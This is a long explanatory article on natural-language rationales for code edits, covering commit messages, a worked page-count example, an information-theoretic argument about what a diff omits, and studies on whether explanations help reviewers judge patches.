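# Natural-language rationales for code edits as training targets

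## What is a rationale for a code edit, and how can it be a training target?

A rationale for a code edit is a short explanation, attached to a change in a program, of what the change does and why someone wants it. Programmers have long written rationales by hand, mostly as notes stored with their changes. Language models that write software can produce them too, so whoever trains such a model must choose whether to score only the code or the rationale as well.

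### Edits, diffs and commit messages

Most software projects use version control software, which keeps every earlier state of the code so that people can compare states or go back to one. The best-known example is Git, whose glossary defines a commit as a single point in a project's history. When a programmer records a commit, Git stores the new contents with a log message describing the changes, usually called the commit message.

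An edit is one change to a program, treated as one step of work. Its diff lists the lines the edit removes, marked with minus signs, and the lines it adds, marked with plus signs. Otherwise, a diff normally contains only a few unchanged lines to show where the edit was made.

For example, Hamano added 29 lines to the section on describing changes in *SubmittingPatches*, Git's guide for contributors. In the commit title, he described the edit as explaining why the project cares about log messages, and he added one sentence saying that the section should also cover whom a good description helps. The diff shows what the guide now contains, and the message adds what Hamano thought the old version lacked.

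Programmers who work together usually propose a change before adding it to the main version. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes a pull request as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch (a parallel line of the project) into another. A pull request contains a description, the commits, the results of automated checks such as tests, and the diff, which reviewers can comment on line by line. A rationale can therefore be the message on one commit or the description of a whole pull request.

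### Two edits that pass the same test

Suppose a website lists items in pages, and a function called page_count works out how many pages it needs. The function returns total // size, where the double slash means division that throws away the remainder. With 25 items at 10 a page it returns 2, and visitors never see the last 5 items. Here is the diff of one repair, edit A:

```
 def page_count(total, size):
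-    return total // size
+    return (total + size - 1) // size
```

Edit B replaces the same line with total // size + 1. Both edits give 3 pages for 25 items, so a test on 25 items passes both. They differ elsewhere:

| Items (10 a page) | Pages needed | Old code | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 21 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 25 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 30 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

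The results in the table follow from treating each total as q full pages plus r leftover items, where r is smaller than the page size. The old code returns q. Edit A returns q when r is 0 and q + 1 otherwise, because adding size − 1 brings any total with a remainder to at least the next multiple of the page size, but leaves an exact multiple one short of the next. Edit B always returns q + 1. The edits therefore disagree only when r is 0, which is one total in ten at 10 items a page. The old code was already correct for those totals, so Edit B fixes the totals with a remainder but breaks all the others.

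A checker who reads the rationale "round up so that a partial last page is shown" has a reason to ask what happens when there is no partial last page, and to try 20 items. With 20 items, edit A gives 2 pages, while edit B gives 3, the last one empty. The test on 25 items gave no reason to try 20, though a careful reader of the code might have thought of it anyway.

### The what and the why

In that sentence, "Round up" is the what, a summary of the change. The rest is the why, the purpose of the edit, meaning the result the programmer wants and the need behind it.

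The division between what a change does and why it was made comes from practice. In *What Makes a Good Commit Message?*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reviewed 46 research papers and the top 50 results of a web search, and asked 30 experienced open-source developers what a good message contains. About 93% of the developers wanted both the what and the why. The team then labelled almost 1,600 messages from five popular Java projects and found that about 44% lacked at least one of the two, even under lenient rules. "Fix typo a->an" did not count as lacking a why, since any reader can supply the reason, and a bare link to a bug report counted as giving one.

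*SubmittingPatches*, Git's guide for contributors, recommends writing down the purpose of a change because the code may not do what its author wanted, as in edit B, and a stated aim lets a later programmer fix it. The guide also asks for an explanation full enough for people to judge whether the change is a good idea before they read the code to see how well it does what the explanation describes. These judgements are separate. For example, showing the partial last page is a good idea under either edit, but only edit A does it properly. Git for Windows' *Good commits* adds that a message should not repeat what a reader can easily deduce from the code changes, so most of a message's value is in the information the diff lacks.

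It makes sense to grade the two parts separately for the same reason. In *Evaluating Generated Commit Messages with Large Language Models*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had developers rate the what and the why of each message separately. They also point out that one diff can have several valid messages. For example, "Use ceiling division in page_count" and "show the last items when they do not fill a page" both describe edit A correctly but share almost no words.

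Some edits, called tangled changes, have no single reason because they serve several unrelated purposes, such as repairing page_count and changing the colour of the page buttons. Tian and colleagues removed 52 commits that contained more than one change before counting anything, and *SubmittingPatches* treats an overlong description as a sign that the author should probably split the commit.

### Faithful to the change, faithful to the process

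A rationale is faithful when it describes the diff accurately and omits nothing important. When it isn't, the result is a message-code inconsistency. In *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the term covers messages that omit, exaggerate or misrepresent parts of a change, and messages that state an intention the code does not carry out. The paper cites event-stream, a widely used JavaScript library. In 2018, a commit whose message described a routine update added a component with a hidden backdoor, built to steal Bitcoin wallet keys, and it went unnoticed for months.

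Milder cases are harder to spot. If the rationale for edit B were "round up so that a partial last page is shown", it would be true for 25 items but false for 20, because edit B adds a page whether or not there is a partial one. "Add one to the page count" would describe edit B exactly, but it would give a checker much less information.

A rationale is faithful to the process when it states what actually led the model to make the edit. Suppose a model saw a failing test that expected 3, tried formulas until the test passed, and happened to stop at edit A. The sentence about the partial last page would then describe the diff correctly but misreport how the edit came about. A reader can check the description against the code but can't check the reported process, because the diff doesn't record how the model arrived at the edit.

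Training data can deliberately pair an edit with a rationale that played no part in producing it. To build examples for its code-editing model, *Satori-SWE* (2025) gave a language model the correct patch (an edit in the form of a diff) and told it to explain the reasoning behind the patch. The explanation may describe the patch well, but it cannot be a record of how the patch was produced, because the model wrote it after seeing the finished patch.

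### Feedback on the steps of a task

Even when code can be run, the usual reason to care about explanations in training a model is process supervision, which gives feedback on the steps of a piece of work as well as on its final result. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) distinguishes this from outcome supervision, where the learner sees what happened at each step and whether the whole attempt succeeded, but not whether each step was correct. Process supervision adds a label for every step, and these labels are hard to obtain because a human expert or a formal checker has to judge each one.

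The idea reached language models largely through mathematics. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) was an early comparison of feedback on reasoning steps with feedback on final answers. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) then trained graders with each kind of feedback and had each grader pick the best of 500 attempted solutions to a problem. The grader trained on steps did significantly better at every amount of training data, partly because checking only final answers accepts solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. Edit B on the 25-item test is the same kind of accident. The paper cautions that its maths problems probably exaggerate this weakness, so the gain may not be the same size for code.

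Process supervision for software has so far mostly meant scoring actions. *SWE-Shepherd* (2026) scores the actions of a coding agent (a model that works on a program by itself). Each action, such as reading a file, editing code or running a test, gets a score for its estimated contribution to solving the problem. *SWE-MILE* (2026) rewards an agent for reaching the files it needs and for each additional failing test it fixes. These scores indicate whether a step helped, and they don't require anyone to state what the step was for.

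A rationale would give a grader (a person, program or model that scores an edit or its explanation) more to score at each step. *Solving math word problems* makes the general point that written reasoning helps make feedback on the process possible. But it also used written reasoning with outcome feedback, so having a model write out its reasons is not enough for process supervision. Training must also use the text, either as an example to imitate or as something to grade.

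### Three uses of a rationale in training

A rationale can enter training as an input that tells the model what to edit. For example, *Can It Edit?* (2023), the paper behind the EditCoder models, trained on commits but computed the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, only on the code after the change. *AgentPack* (2025), a collection of changes written jointly by people and coding agents, similarly puts the description and the old code in the prompt and the new code in the completion. A model trained this way on page_count would read "round up so that a partial last page is shown" and learn to write the new line, but it would get no practice in writing the rationale itself.

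A model can also be trained to imitate rationales. *CommitLLM* (2026) trained a general model with 7 billion parameters to write commit messages, using CommitPackFT, a set of commits with their human-written messages. *Can It Edit?* uses a filtered part of the same collection as one of its training sets, but there the messages are the input rather than the output. Imitation needs only examples, not a grader, but the model learns whatever the examples contain. If 44% of human messages fail to say what changed or why, as in the projects that Tian and colleagues sampled, a model trained on an unfiltered collection learns to write such messages too. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, still lists matching the developer's intent among the open problems of message generation.

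Explanations written after the fact can also teach a model to make claims before it has evidence for them. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) considers this risk in training on records of an agent's work that someone generated with the correct patch in view. Such a record may contain claims that no honest investigation could have supported at that point.

Finally, a model can be rewarded for the rationales it writes. A grader scores each rationale, and training makes high-scoring texts more likely. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 50 papers on rewards for software work. They found that rewards for descriptions of code usually measure overlap with a reference text, often using BLEU, which counts shared runs of words. Overlap measures wording more directly than truth, so the two valid messages given earlier for edit A would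 score badly against each other.

The survey also covers less obvious designs, including two that resemble a reward for edit rationales. CoaCor rewards a description of code for being useful, measured by how well a search model can find the code with its help. Posterior-GRPO rewards the quality of a model's reasoning only after the code has passed its tests, although edit B would pass as easily as edit A if the only test used 25 items. Neither design rewards rationales for edits specifically, and the survey's table of ten task families has no row for messages about edits.

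A training target is an output that a model learns to imitate or earns reward for. A rationale in the prompt is therefore not a target, and the case for rationales as training targets has to rest on evidence from models trained to write them through imitation or reward. Results from models that only read descriptions are indirect evidence at best. They can show that a good description helps a model find the right edit, but not whether a model gains anything by writing one.

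The value of that case depends on three questions. The first is whether a reviewer who has the sentence about the partial last page finds the fault in edit B more often, or sooner, than a reviewer who has only the diff. The second is whether the reviewer can trust the sentence, since a model could attach it to either edit and might have made the edit for some other reason. The third is whether grading the sentence along with the code also grades the purpose of the edit, which the test on 25 items did not grade.

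## What does a diff leave unsaid about the purpose of an edit?

A diff records which lines changed, but programmers can make the same change for different purposes. Edit B of `page_count`, which replaced `total // size` with `total // size + 1`, looked like a botched repair because its author wanted to show a partial last page, but the same line is correct for another purpose.

Suppose visitors can add items to the website, and its owner wants the last page to always have room for one more. Twenty items at 10 a page fill two pages, so the site needs a third, empty page for the next item. Twenty-five items leave five free places on the third page, so three pages are enough. The right answer is the number of full pages plus one, which is what edit B returns. Edit A, which was the correct repair before, now fails whenever the last page is full.

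Or the owner may want to show every item and also to display one page when there are no items at all, so that visitors see a friendly notice instead of an error. Neither edit does that for every total:

| Items (10 a page) | Needed to show every item | Needed to leave room for a new item | Needed to show every item, with one page for an empty list | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
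| 20 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 25 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 30 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

A grader who sees only edit B's diff can work out the last column, but can't know which of the three "needed" columns to compare it with.

Tests help only for the inputs they cover. A test that expects 3 pages for 25 items fits all three purposes. A test that expects 2 pages for 20 items rules out leaving room for a new item, but separating the other two purposes takes another test, on an empty list. Whoever writes the expected 2 must also already know the purpose. A tester working only from edit B could just as easily write 3, and edit B would pass.

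Some purposes require the same output for every input, so no test of the output can distinguish them. For example, the owner may want every item shown because customers complained, or because a contract with the sellers requires it. The code is the same either way, but the reason matters to a programmer who later wants to hide old items.

### What a message can add to the diff

Information theory gives an exact form of this argument. Let Z be the purpose of an edit, D its diff and M the message attached to it. A reader who has the diff is still uncertain about the purpose, and H(Z|D) measures that uncertainty in bits. It is 0 when the reader is sure and 1 when two purposes are equally likely. H(Z|D,M) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the reader has the message too. The difference is the news about the purpose that the message adds to the diff:

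I(Z;M|D) = H(Z|D) − H(Z|D,M)

Now suppose the writer of the message, a person or a model, had nothing but the diff. Chance may affect the wording, but that chance has no connection with the purpose. So once the diff is fixed, any given message is as likely under one purpose as under another, or P(M|D,Z) = P(M|D). Bayes' rule gives the reader's new probability for each purpose:

P(Z|D,M) = P(Z|D) × P(M|D,Z) / P(M|D)

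The two terms on the right cancel, which leaves P(Z|D,M) = P(Z|D). The message doesn't change the reader's probabilities, so their uncertainty stays the same and I(Z;M|D) = 0. This is a case of the data processing inequality, the rule that processing data cannot add information about where it came from.

In an invented example for edit B that ignores the empty list, a reader who knows this sort of website gives 75% to "show every item" and 25% to "leave room for a new one", an uncertainty of 0.81 bits. A model that has only the diff writes "round up so that a partial last page is shown" nine times in ten, whatever the owner wanted, so a reader who finds that sentence should still give 75% to showing every item. The model has guessed the owner's wishes from evidence the reader already had, though the sentence looks like a report of them.

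A writer who saw the owner's request can do better. If the writer always describes the request correctly, the message removes all 0.81 bits of the reader's uncertainty. If the writer names the wrong purpose one time in ten, the sentence about the partial last page raises the reader's 75% to about 96%, and the average gain drops by about half, to 0.41 bits. The reader also can't always tell which messages are wrong. An issue report (a user's or programmer's written account of a problem) or a plan could take the place of the request, as long as the writer learns something from it about the purpose that the reader doesn't know.

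The zero applies only to a reader who extracts everything the diff contains. Real readers are short of time and often new to the code, so a message can help them even if it only states what they could have worked out from the diff. "Adds a page even when the last one is full" can be written from the diff of edit B alone, and it may be the most useful sentence anyone could give a checker. A model may also know better than a beginner what page-counting code is usually for, but that is knowledge about websites in general, not about this owner. Finally, D has to stand for everything the reader has. If the writer also read the comments in the rest of the file and the reader didn't, the message can contain information the reader lacks.

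This also limits what a model can learn by imitating rationales. Human messages often contain reasons that the writer knew from elsewhere. A model trained to reproduce those reasons from diffs alone can at best learn which reasons usually accompany such diffs, so it gets good at writing plausible purposes. Putting the request for the edit in the input changes the task, because the model then has information about the purpose to report.

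Recent work on message generation treats the why in much the same way. In *Beyond Similarity-Based Generation* (2026), a tool called TraceMsg summarizes the what from the diff but has to infer the why, because intent "cannot be fully recovered from the commit diff alone". To improve the inference, it picks out the file most relevant to the change, then uses its own summary as an extra input. By the argument above, that may improve the guess but adds no new information, because the summary also came from the diff. TraceMsg then uses the message to look for the issue report behind the commit, which can contain new information. ISAC, the system in *LLM-Enhanced Commit Message Generation via Issue Information* (2026), gives the model the issue's title and body from the start, along with the diff, because they can supply the background of a problem, limits on the design and the expected effects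 of the change.

### Fifteen parts of a rationale

"Purpose" is a rough word for what readers are missing. Al Safwan, Elarnaoty and Servant (2022), in *Developers’ Need for the Rationale of Code Commits*, asked 20 software developers to break down the rationale of a commit into parts. Each developer first recalled a real case of looking for a rationale and proposed a breakdown, and only then saw a draft list of nine parts from earlier research, which they could extend or cut. They proposed 18 additions. The researchers merged those that overlapped and arrived at 15 components in four groups:

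| Group | Component | What the reader wants to know |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Goal | What the author was trying to achieve |
| | Need | Why that was necessary |
| | Benefits | What good it does |
| Design | Constraints | What limited the author's choices |
| | Alternatives | Which other solutions were possible |
| | Selected alternative | Why the author preferred this one |
| | Dependency | Which other changes this one relies on |
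| Execution | Committer | Who made the change |
| | Time | Why it happened when it did |
| | Location | Which files or other parts changed |
| | Modifications | What exactly changed in them |
| | Explanation of modifications | How the implementation works in detail |
| Evaluation | Validation | How the change achieves its goal |
| | Maturity stage | Whether the code is finished or a stopgap |
| | Side effects | What else the change affects |

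The diff shows where the code changed and how, and version control records who committed the change and when. Most of the rest is missing or only implied. For page_count, the need might be that sellers had complained that they couldn't find their newest items, and a constraint might be that the fix couldn't change the database.

The list combines what different developers wanted, so readers shouldn't expect all 15 parts in one message. Some of the developers disagreed about what belongs on it. One thought that goal and need are usually the same, and another dropped validation because it explains why code is correct, not why it exists. Al Safwan and colleagues also surveyed 26 more developers about their experience with each part. Across the interviews and the survey, developers found side effects and alternatives especially hard to track down, and they seldom recorded alternatives, constraints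 or maturity stage. In hard cases, 68% spent more than 20 minutes looking for a rationale. These are recollections from a small group, recruited partly through mailing lists at the researchers' own university, so they are better evidence of what developers feel they lack than of what projects contain.

### How often programmers write the purpose down

Tian and colleagues checked commit messages for two things: a description of what changed and the reason for it. They found that 44% of messages lacked at least one of these. Of all messages, 28% had only the description, 12% had only the reason, and a few had neither. The share with both ranged from about 42% to about 82% across projects. Two of the researchers labelled the messages independently and rarely disagreed, and outside developers who labelled 120 of them gave the same label in 102 cases. The sample ends in February 2021, before language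 models wrote many commit messages, so the figures are best read as history.

Even the other 56% is a generous count, because the labelling rules were lenient. The team looked more closely at 271 messages it had labelled as having both parts. In 19 of them the reason was only a link, and another 49 left it out because it seemed obvious, so a quarter contained no written reason. Leaving out the reason does little harm when the edit corrects a spelling mistake, but relying on a link is riskier because the page can disappear. *18 Million Links in Commit Messages* (2023) classed between 34% and 43% of the links in its three samples as unknown, with the error code for a missing page. Those samples include links of every kind, so the share may be higher or lower for links to bug reports. According to *Automated Commit Message Generation with Large Language Models* (2024), Li and colleagues later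 cleaned the labels using the contents of the issue reports and pull requests.

Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, went further and searched the documents around each commit. From the same 1,649 commits, they removed those that changed no Java file, mixed several changes or were unusually large, then drew 63 at random from the remaining 830, with 12 or 13 from each of the five projects. For each commit they collected the message, linked issue reports and pull requests, review comments, and the comments in the changed code. Two people read 2,602 sentences and marked any that expressed a component of rationale.

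They looked for nine of the 15 components. They left out benefits because it was too hard to distinguish from need, and the five execution components because version control already records them. That is not quite true of time, since a date doesn't explain why someone made the change then. They found seven of the nine, all but constraints and dependency.

| Component | Commits with it anywhere | Only in the message | Only in other documents | In both |
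|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 61 | 19 | 1 | 41 |
| Need | 34 | 2 | 24 | 8 |
| Alternatives | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Selected alternative | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Validation | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Side effects | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Maturity stage | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Only 10 of the 63 messages explained why the change was necessary, which is the row that matters most here. For another 24 commits, the explanation was elsewhere, mostly in issue reports and pull requests, so a writer with access to those could have included it in the message. For the remaining 29, the researchers found no stated need in the documents. A model asked why those edits were made would have to guess or ask someone, unless the reason was obvious. The researchers didn't search chat logs or mailing lists, which may hold some of the missing reasons.

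Ten of the 63 messages recorded a need, a far smaller share than the 68% that gave some kind of why in the earlier count, although both samples come from the same pool. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. Sun and colleagues counted high-level and low-level descriptions of a change as its goal, including one about adding a version of a function that accepts a custom status code, which is closer to the what than the why. Tian and colleagues counted statements of aim, such as making a class easier to extend, as a why, but these can fall under goal in the later study. Need is therefore a stricter measure of the why. It is also less certain, because a sample of 63 leaves a margin of roughly 12 percentage points either way on the share of commits with a recorded need, and the sample excludes large edits.

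A commit from OkHttp, a widely used library for sending web requests, shows how a diff can omit the need behind an edit. The commit removed code for ALPN, an extension of the web's encryption protocol that lets a program tell a server which other protocols it supports. The commit message, "Dropping ALPN support", stated the goal but not the reason. From the diff, a reader might suppose that nobody used the feature any more, or that something better had replaced it. According to two issue reports, the reason was that apps crashed on Android 4.4, where a call that ALPN depended on was not safe when several parts of a program ran at once. One of the reports also records workarounds that developers considered using until a repaired version of Android was in wide use. A programmer would not learn from the commit message that ALPN can be brought back once the faulty Android version no longer matters.

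A comment in the changed file mentioned the Android bug, so a model that read the whole file could have learned part of the reason for the edit. But only 3 of the 68 sets of ordinary code comments in the study contained any rationale.

### Recovering the purpose from other documents

Sun and colleagues built a tool called Argus to automate this search. It gathers the documents linked to a commit, then uses a language model to label each sentence that expresses a goal, a need or an alternative and to write a short summary of each. When it works, the summary includes information missing from the diff. For example, one commit in Retrofit, a library built on OkHttp, let programmers choose the status code of a successful response. Argus found the need in the pull request, where a developer wanted to test how an app handled success codes other than the usual one.

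The team used 13 of the commits to write the model's instructions and tested Argus on the other 50. Argus found 164 of the 176 labels that the human readers had assigned (93.2% recall), but it also added 155 that they had not, so only 51.4% of its labels were right (its precision). Precision was lowest where the diff is least informative, at 15.4% for alternatives, compared with 39.2% for needs and 76.6% for goals.

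The researchers deliberately favoured recall in the first step, because a sentence missed there is lost, whereas a later step or a developer can discard a wrong one. The later step often failed to do so. In 9 of 33 cases, Argus wrote a need where the human readers had found none, and in 9 of 14 cases it did the same for alternatives. Typically, it had mistaken a problem mentioned in a discussion for the reason behind the commit. Access to the right documents allowed the tool to provide new information, but it sometimes attached a real complaint to the wrong edit, which could mislead a reader more than a vague message would.

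Newer models did not solve this problem. Argus used OpenAI's o4-mini. With the same instructions, GPT-5.2 reached 42.3% precision and Gemini 3 Flash reached 29.4%, with about the same recall. Instructions tailored to GPT-5.2 raised its precision to 52.4%. The researchers suggest that stronger models may identify reasons in sentences that only give background, though they didn't test this.

Twelve Java programmers then judged Argus's summaries for 18 commits, each seeing the message, diff and summary for up to three commits. In 29 of 35 ratings they agreed that the summary helped them understand the reasons for the change, and in 30 of 35 that it could save effort. The second result fits the information argument even for readers who could have opened the issue report. Only about a fifth of the sentences in issue reports with any rationale expressed it, so a summary can spare a reader much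 searching even if it contains nothing beyond the report.

These ratings are weak evidence that the summaries work. The programmers came from the researchers' professional network, and most had fewer than five years' experience. They estimated the effort saved. The researchers did not time them, give some of them the same commits without summaries, or check whether they had understood the changes. One participant noticed that a summary did not match its commit, and three wanted the tool to show which document each reason came from.

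## Do rationales make edits easier to check?

The programmers who rated Argus's summaries only estimated how much effort the summaries would save. Kang, Yoo and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging*, measured reviewers' time and accuracy. The reviewers faced the same problem as someone comparing edits A and B of `page_count`, because every patch passed the test that had exposed the bug but some were wrong.

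### Judging patches with and without an explanation

The explanations came from AutoSD, a program repair tool. A language model proposes a hypothesis about the bug and a way to test it, such as stopping the program at a line and printing a value. A debugger runs the test, and the model decides from the result whether the hypothesis holds. After at most three rounds, the model writes a patch. The explanation is the log of these rounds, so it is longer than a typical commit message and includes values observed while the program ran.

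Kang and colleagues picked 12 bugs for which AutoSD had written a patch that passed the tests. Six came from real Python projects and six from short exercises that the researchers had broken on purpose. Eight of the 12 patches were correct. Twenty participants (14 students and six professional developers) each judged six patches, three of them with AutoSD's explanation. For each patch, they said whether it was correct or that they were unsure.

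The explanations gave people more to read but did not significantly change how long they spent on any patch. Participants were more accurate with the explanation on seven of the 12 problems, including five of the six real bugs, and less accurate on two. One of the real patches added a call that converts text to lower case, which looks arbitrary in a diff. The log showed that the program had failed on a header spelled "Chunked", with a capital letter, so participants could quickly connect the patch to the failing test.

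A poor explanation could also help. For one wrong patch, AutoSD failed to confirm any of its hypotheses, and the model began to attribute the failure to the test. Few participants liked that explanation, but those who saw it judged the patch more accurately than those who didn't, perhaps because it showed that the investigation had failed, a warning that a confident one-line message would have hidden.

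The two losses had different causes. On one patch, the explanation made participants more cautious, and they answered that they needed more information. On the other, those who answered wrongly had accepted AutoSD's reasoning without much scrutiny.

About five people judged each patch with the explanation and about five without it, so a single answer changes the accuracy for a patch by about 20 percentage points. Nine problems showed a difference, and seven favoured the explanation. If each of the nine were equally likely to go either way, at least seven would favour the explanation about 9% of the time, so chance could reasonably explain the overall result. The experiment shows that an explanation can help or mislead a reviewer, but not how often it does either.

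Students and professionals also differed in their opinions of the explanations. Ten of the 14 students missed them when they weren't available, while only one of the six professionals was satisfied with them. The professionals wanted explanations that connected the patch with the specification or the "business logic" (what the software is supposed to do for its users). Without that connection, they said, they had to verify the explanation rigorously and gained little from it afterwards. AutoSD works from the code, the failing test and sometimes a bug report. It can use these to explain why the code fails the test, but they often don't include the reason anyone wants the tested behaviour.

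### A larger experiment, without the gain

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professionals, judged assertions rather than edits. An assertion is a line of code that states a condition and raises an error if the condition is false. Models can write assertions that describe what a function should return, so a programmer can review one line instead of the whole function.

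Each participant saw up to ten short functions, each with its documentation and one generated assertion, and decided whether the assertion was correct. Some assertions had no comment. Others had a comment that matched the assertion exactly, claimed too much, claimed too little, or did both. The researchers preregistered the prediction that comments would improve accuracy, depending on their quality.

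Comments, even exact ones, didn't significantly improve participants' accuracy in judging assertions. Participants recognized 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. One function returned the elements that two lists have in common, each listed once. Its incorrect assertion rejected a correct answer if the first list contained a shared element twice. Only 10% of the participants who judged that assertion noticed the error, whereas 92% recognized the correct assertion for the same function. Participants also spent longer on assertions with exact comments, about 115 seconds compared with about 94 seconds for assertions with no comment.

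This result is stronger evidence than AutoSD's, but it covers a narrower kind of text. The comments restated what the assertion did, and every participant already had documentation explaining what the function was for. An accurate restatement might have saved a hurried reader some effort, but it didn't save these participants any. The AutoSD logs, in contrast, contained the results of running the program, which the patch doesn't show.

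Neither experiment compared reviewers who were told an edit's purpose with reviewers who weren't, although purpose is what a diff most often lacks. The nearest evidence is an experiment that Kaufman and Murali cite. In it, Börstler and Paech (2016) found that comments that did more than restate the code, such as by giving its purpose, made the code more readable but did not necessarily improve comprehension.

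### What predicts that a project will accept an edit

Records of past reviews provide far larger samples but a cruder measure of success. In *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description*, Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026) drew eight recommended elements from 22 guides to writing pull request descriptions. They used a language model to label which elements appeared in about 80,000 pull requests from 156 GitHub projects, and compared six of the elements with the outcome of each review. They also surveyed 64 developers, 57 of whom gave valid answers.

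About 55% of the pull requests stated a purpose, but this had no significant association with acceptance. The odds of acceptance were only 1% higher after the researchers controlled for other influences, such as the size of the change and whether the author was a core member of the project. The best predictor of acceptance was a request for a particular type of feedback, for instance on the design alone, which only 16% of the pull requests included. The published odds ratios put the odds of acceptance 64% to 72% higher with such a request, though the coefficients printed beside them imply only 39% to 55%. The change in probability is smaller. If projects accept 80% of similar pull requests without such a request, the share would rise to about 87% using the larger figures and about 85% or 86% using the smaller ones.

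The developers in the survey ranked the elements in almost the opposite order. They most often considered purpose, reason and links to related issues important, and a request for a type of feedback was near the bottom. Pirouzkhah and colleagues explain the contrast by noting that a stated purpose helps a reviewer understand the change and later serves as a record for programmers who return to the code years afterward, while a request for feedback is useful only during the review, where it directs the reviewer's attention and starts a discussion. Pull requests that asked for feedback took somewhat longer to close and drew more comments. Authors who ask for feedback may also be more willing to revise their work, so the effect of asking can't be fully isolated using these records.

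The study also provides little evidence about why changes were necessary. The researchers distinguished this reason from the goal of a change, which they called its purpose. When their model flagged a reason, human readers agreed in only 30% of cases, so the researchers left that element out. The pull requests date from 2019 or earlier, before models wrote many pull requests.

Even a flawless version of the study would leave the main question open, because acceptance is not correctness. A good rationale should help a reviewer accept edit A and reject edit B. Suppose, as an invented example, that a project receives 80 sound edits and 20 faulty ones:

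| | Sound edits accepted (of 80) | Faulty edits accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without rationales | 72 | 10 | 82 | 18 |
| With rationales | 78 | 4 | 82 | 6 |

The rationales prevent two-thirds of the wrong decisions without changing the acceptance rate. A persuasive but empty rationale could raise the acceptance rate by leading reviewers to accept more faulty edits. Stating an edit's purpose could therefore help reviewers even if it has no measured effect on acceptance, and a positive result for some other element needn't mean that reviewers made better decisions.

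### How large an edit should one rationale cover?

An edit is easier to check against a rationale that states one purpose. A tangled change mixes several purposes, so the reviewer must first work out which lines belong to which. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) tested whether separating such changes helps.

In one experiment, 28 developers and graduate students reviewed two changes to a small Java game. One change added new behaviour for an enemy, and the other moved a method shared by all enemies to a single place. Together the changes covered about 100 lines in seven files and included three defects that the researchers had planted. Half the participants received both changes in one pull request, and the other half received a separate pull request for each change.

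| | One tangled pull request | Two separate pull requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted defects found (of a possible 42) | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Average review time | 853 seconds | 802 seconds | 0.66 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if splitting had no effect. Only the difference in false alarms has a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, and this evidence is only suggestive because the researchers tested several outcomes without correcting for the number of tests. In one false alarm, a reviewer of the tangled version wrote that only one class used a certain method, when other classes used it too.

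Screen recordings suggest an explanation. Reviewers of the separate pull requests more often opened related files to see how the changed code fitted in. In the tangled group, reviewers who reported a defect had most often gone straight from reading the reason for the change to judging whether it was correct, without checking how it fitted in. This approach found eight defects but also produced three of the six false alarms.

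In di Biase and colleagues' study, splitting the changes did not improve reviewers' understanding of the rationale. Reviewers could say what the changes were for with or without the split, perhaps because two purposes in 100 lines are easy to tell apart. The researchers were trying to replicate Tao and Kim (2015), which had found that students completed review tasks better with split changes, in about the same time.

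The experiment gives some support to training models to write one rationale per purpose. It doesn't support a limit on the number of lines, since both groups reviewed the same code. Renaming a function in seven files needs one rationale, while a two-line edit that repairs `page_count` and recolours a button needs two. But a model that had to justify every line would end up restating the code, because a line that only creates a variable may have no purpose until a later line uses it.

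These points are inferences, because di Biase and colleagues gave both groups only a title as a description and did not compare one long rationale with two short ones.

### When an explanation makes a wrong answer convincing

Over-reliance means accepting a system's output without checking it enough. The participants who accepted AutoSD's faulty reasoning did this, and the assertion experiment suggests how incomplete explanations can encourage it. Participants were right 54% of the time when the comment described less than the assertion checked, compared with 63% when there was no comment, though that gap may be due to chance. They did significantly worse with these comments than with exact ones, but were significantly more confident than with no comment (4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.99).

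Comments of this kind omit a condition without saying anything false. An equivalent rationale for edit B is "Add a page for the leftover items." This is true for 25 items but omits that the edit also adds a page when no items are left over. A reader who checks the rationale against the code finds everything it mentions and may stop checking.

In a follow-up, Kaufman and Murali had ten more programmers think aloud as they worked. The English text often guided their reading. In 31 of 50 judgements, the programmer first formed an expectation from the documentation or comment and then looked for it in the code. In the main experiment, participants who wrongly accepted a faulty assertion took about 97 seconds, while those who caught the fault took 123.

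More explanation can increase trust without increasing agreement. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) showed 34 participants real code changes, each with an AI reviewer's recommendation to accept or reject it. The recommendation came alone, with review comments, or with comments and further explanations attached to particular lines. Participants trusted the version with further explanations most but agreed most often (89%) with the version that had only comments. Both trust and agreement were lowest when the recommendation came alone. The researchers suggest that detailed explanations may prompt people to question the advice. However, agreement rates don't measure whether people questioned it wisely, because following a wrong recommendation also counts as agreement.

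Research outside programming offers a way to reconcile these results. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarizes five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who explain over-reliance as a result of people weighing the effort of checking against its benefit. People engaged more with the task when checking took less effort or the stakes were higher. The summary also covers a review by Fok and Weld, who concluded that explanations help only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. On this account, the value printed from a running program helped AutoSD's reviewers because they could compare it with the patch, whereas a fluent restatement gives a reader little to check.

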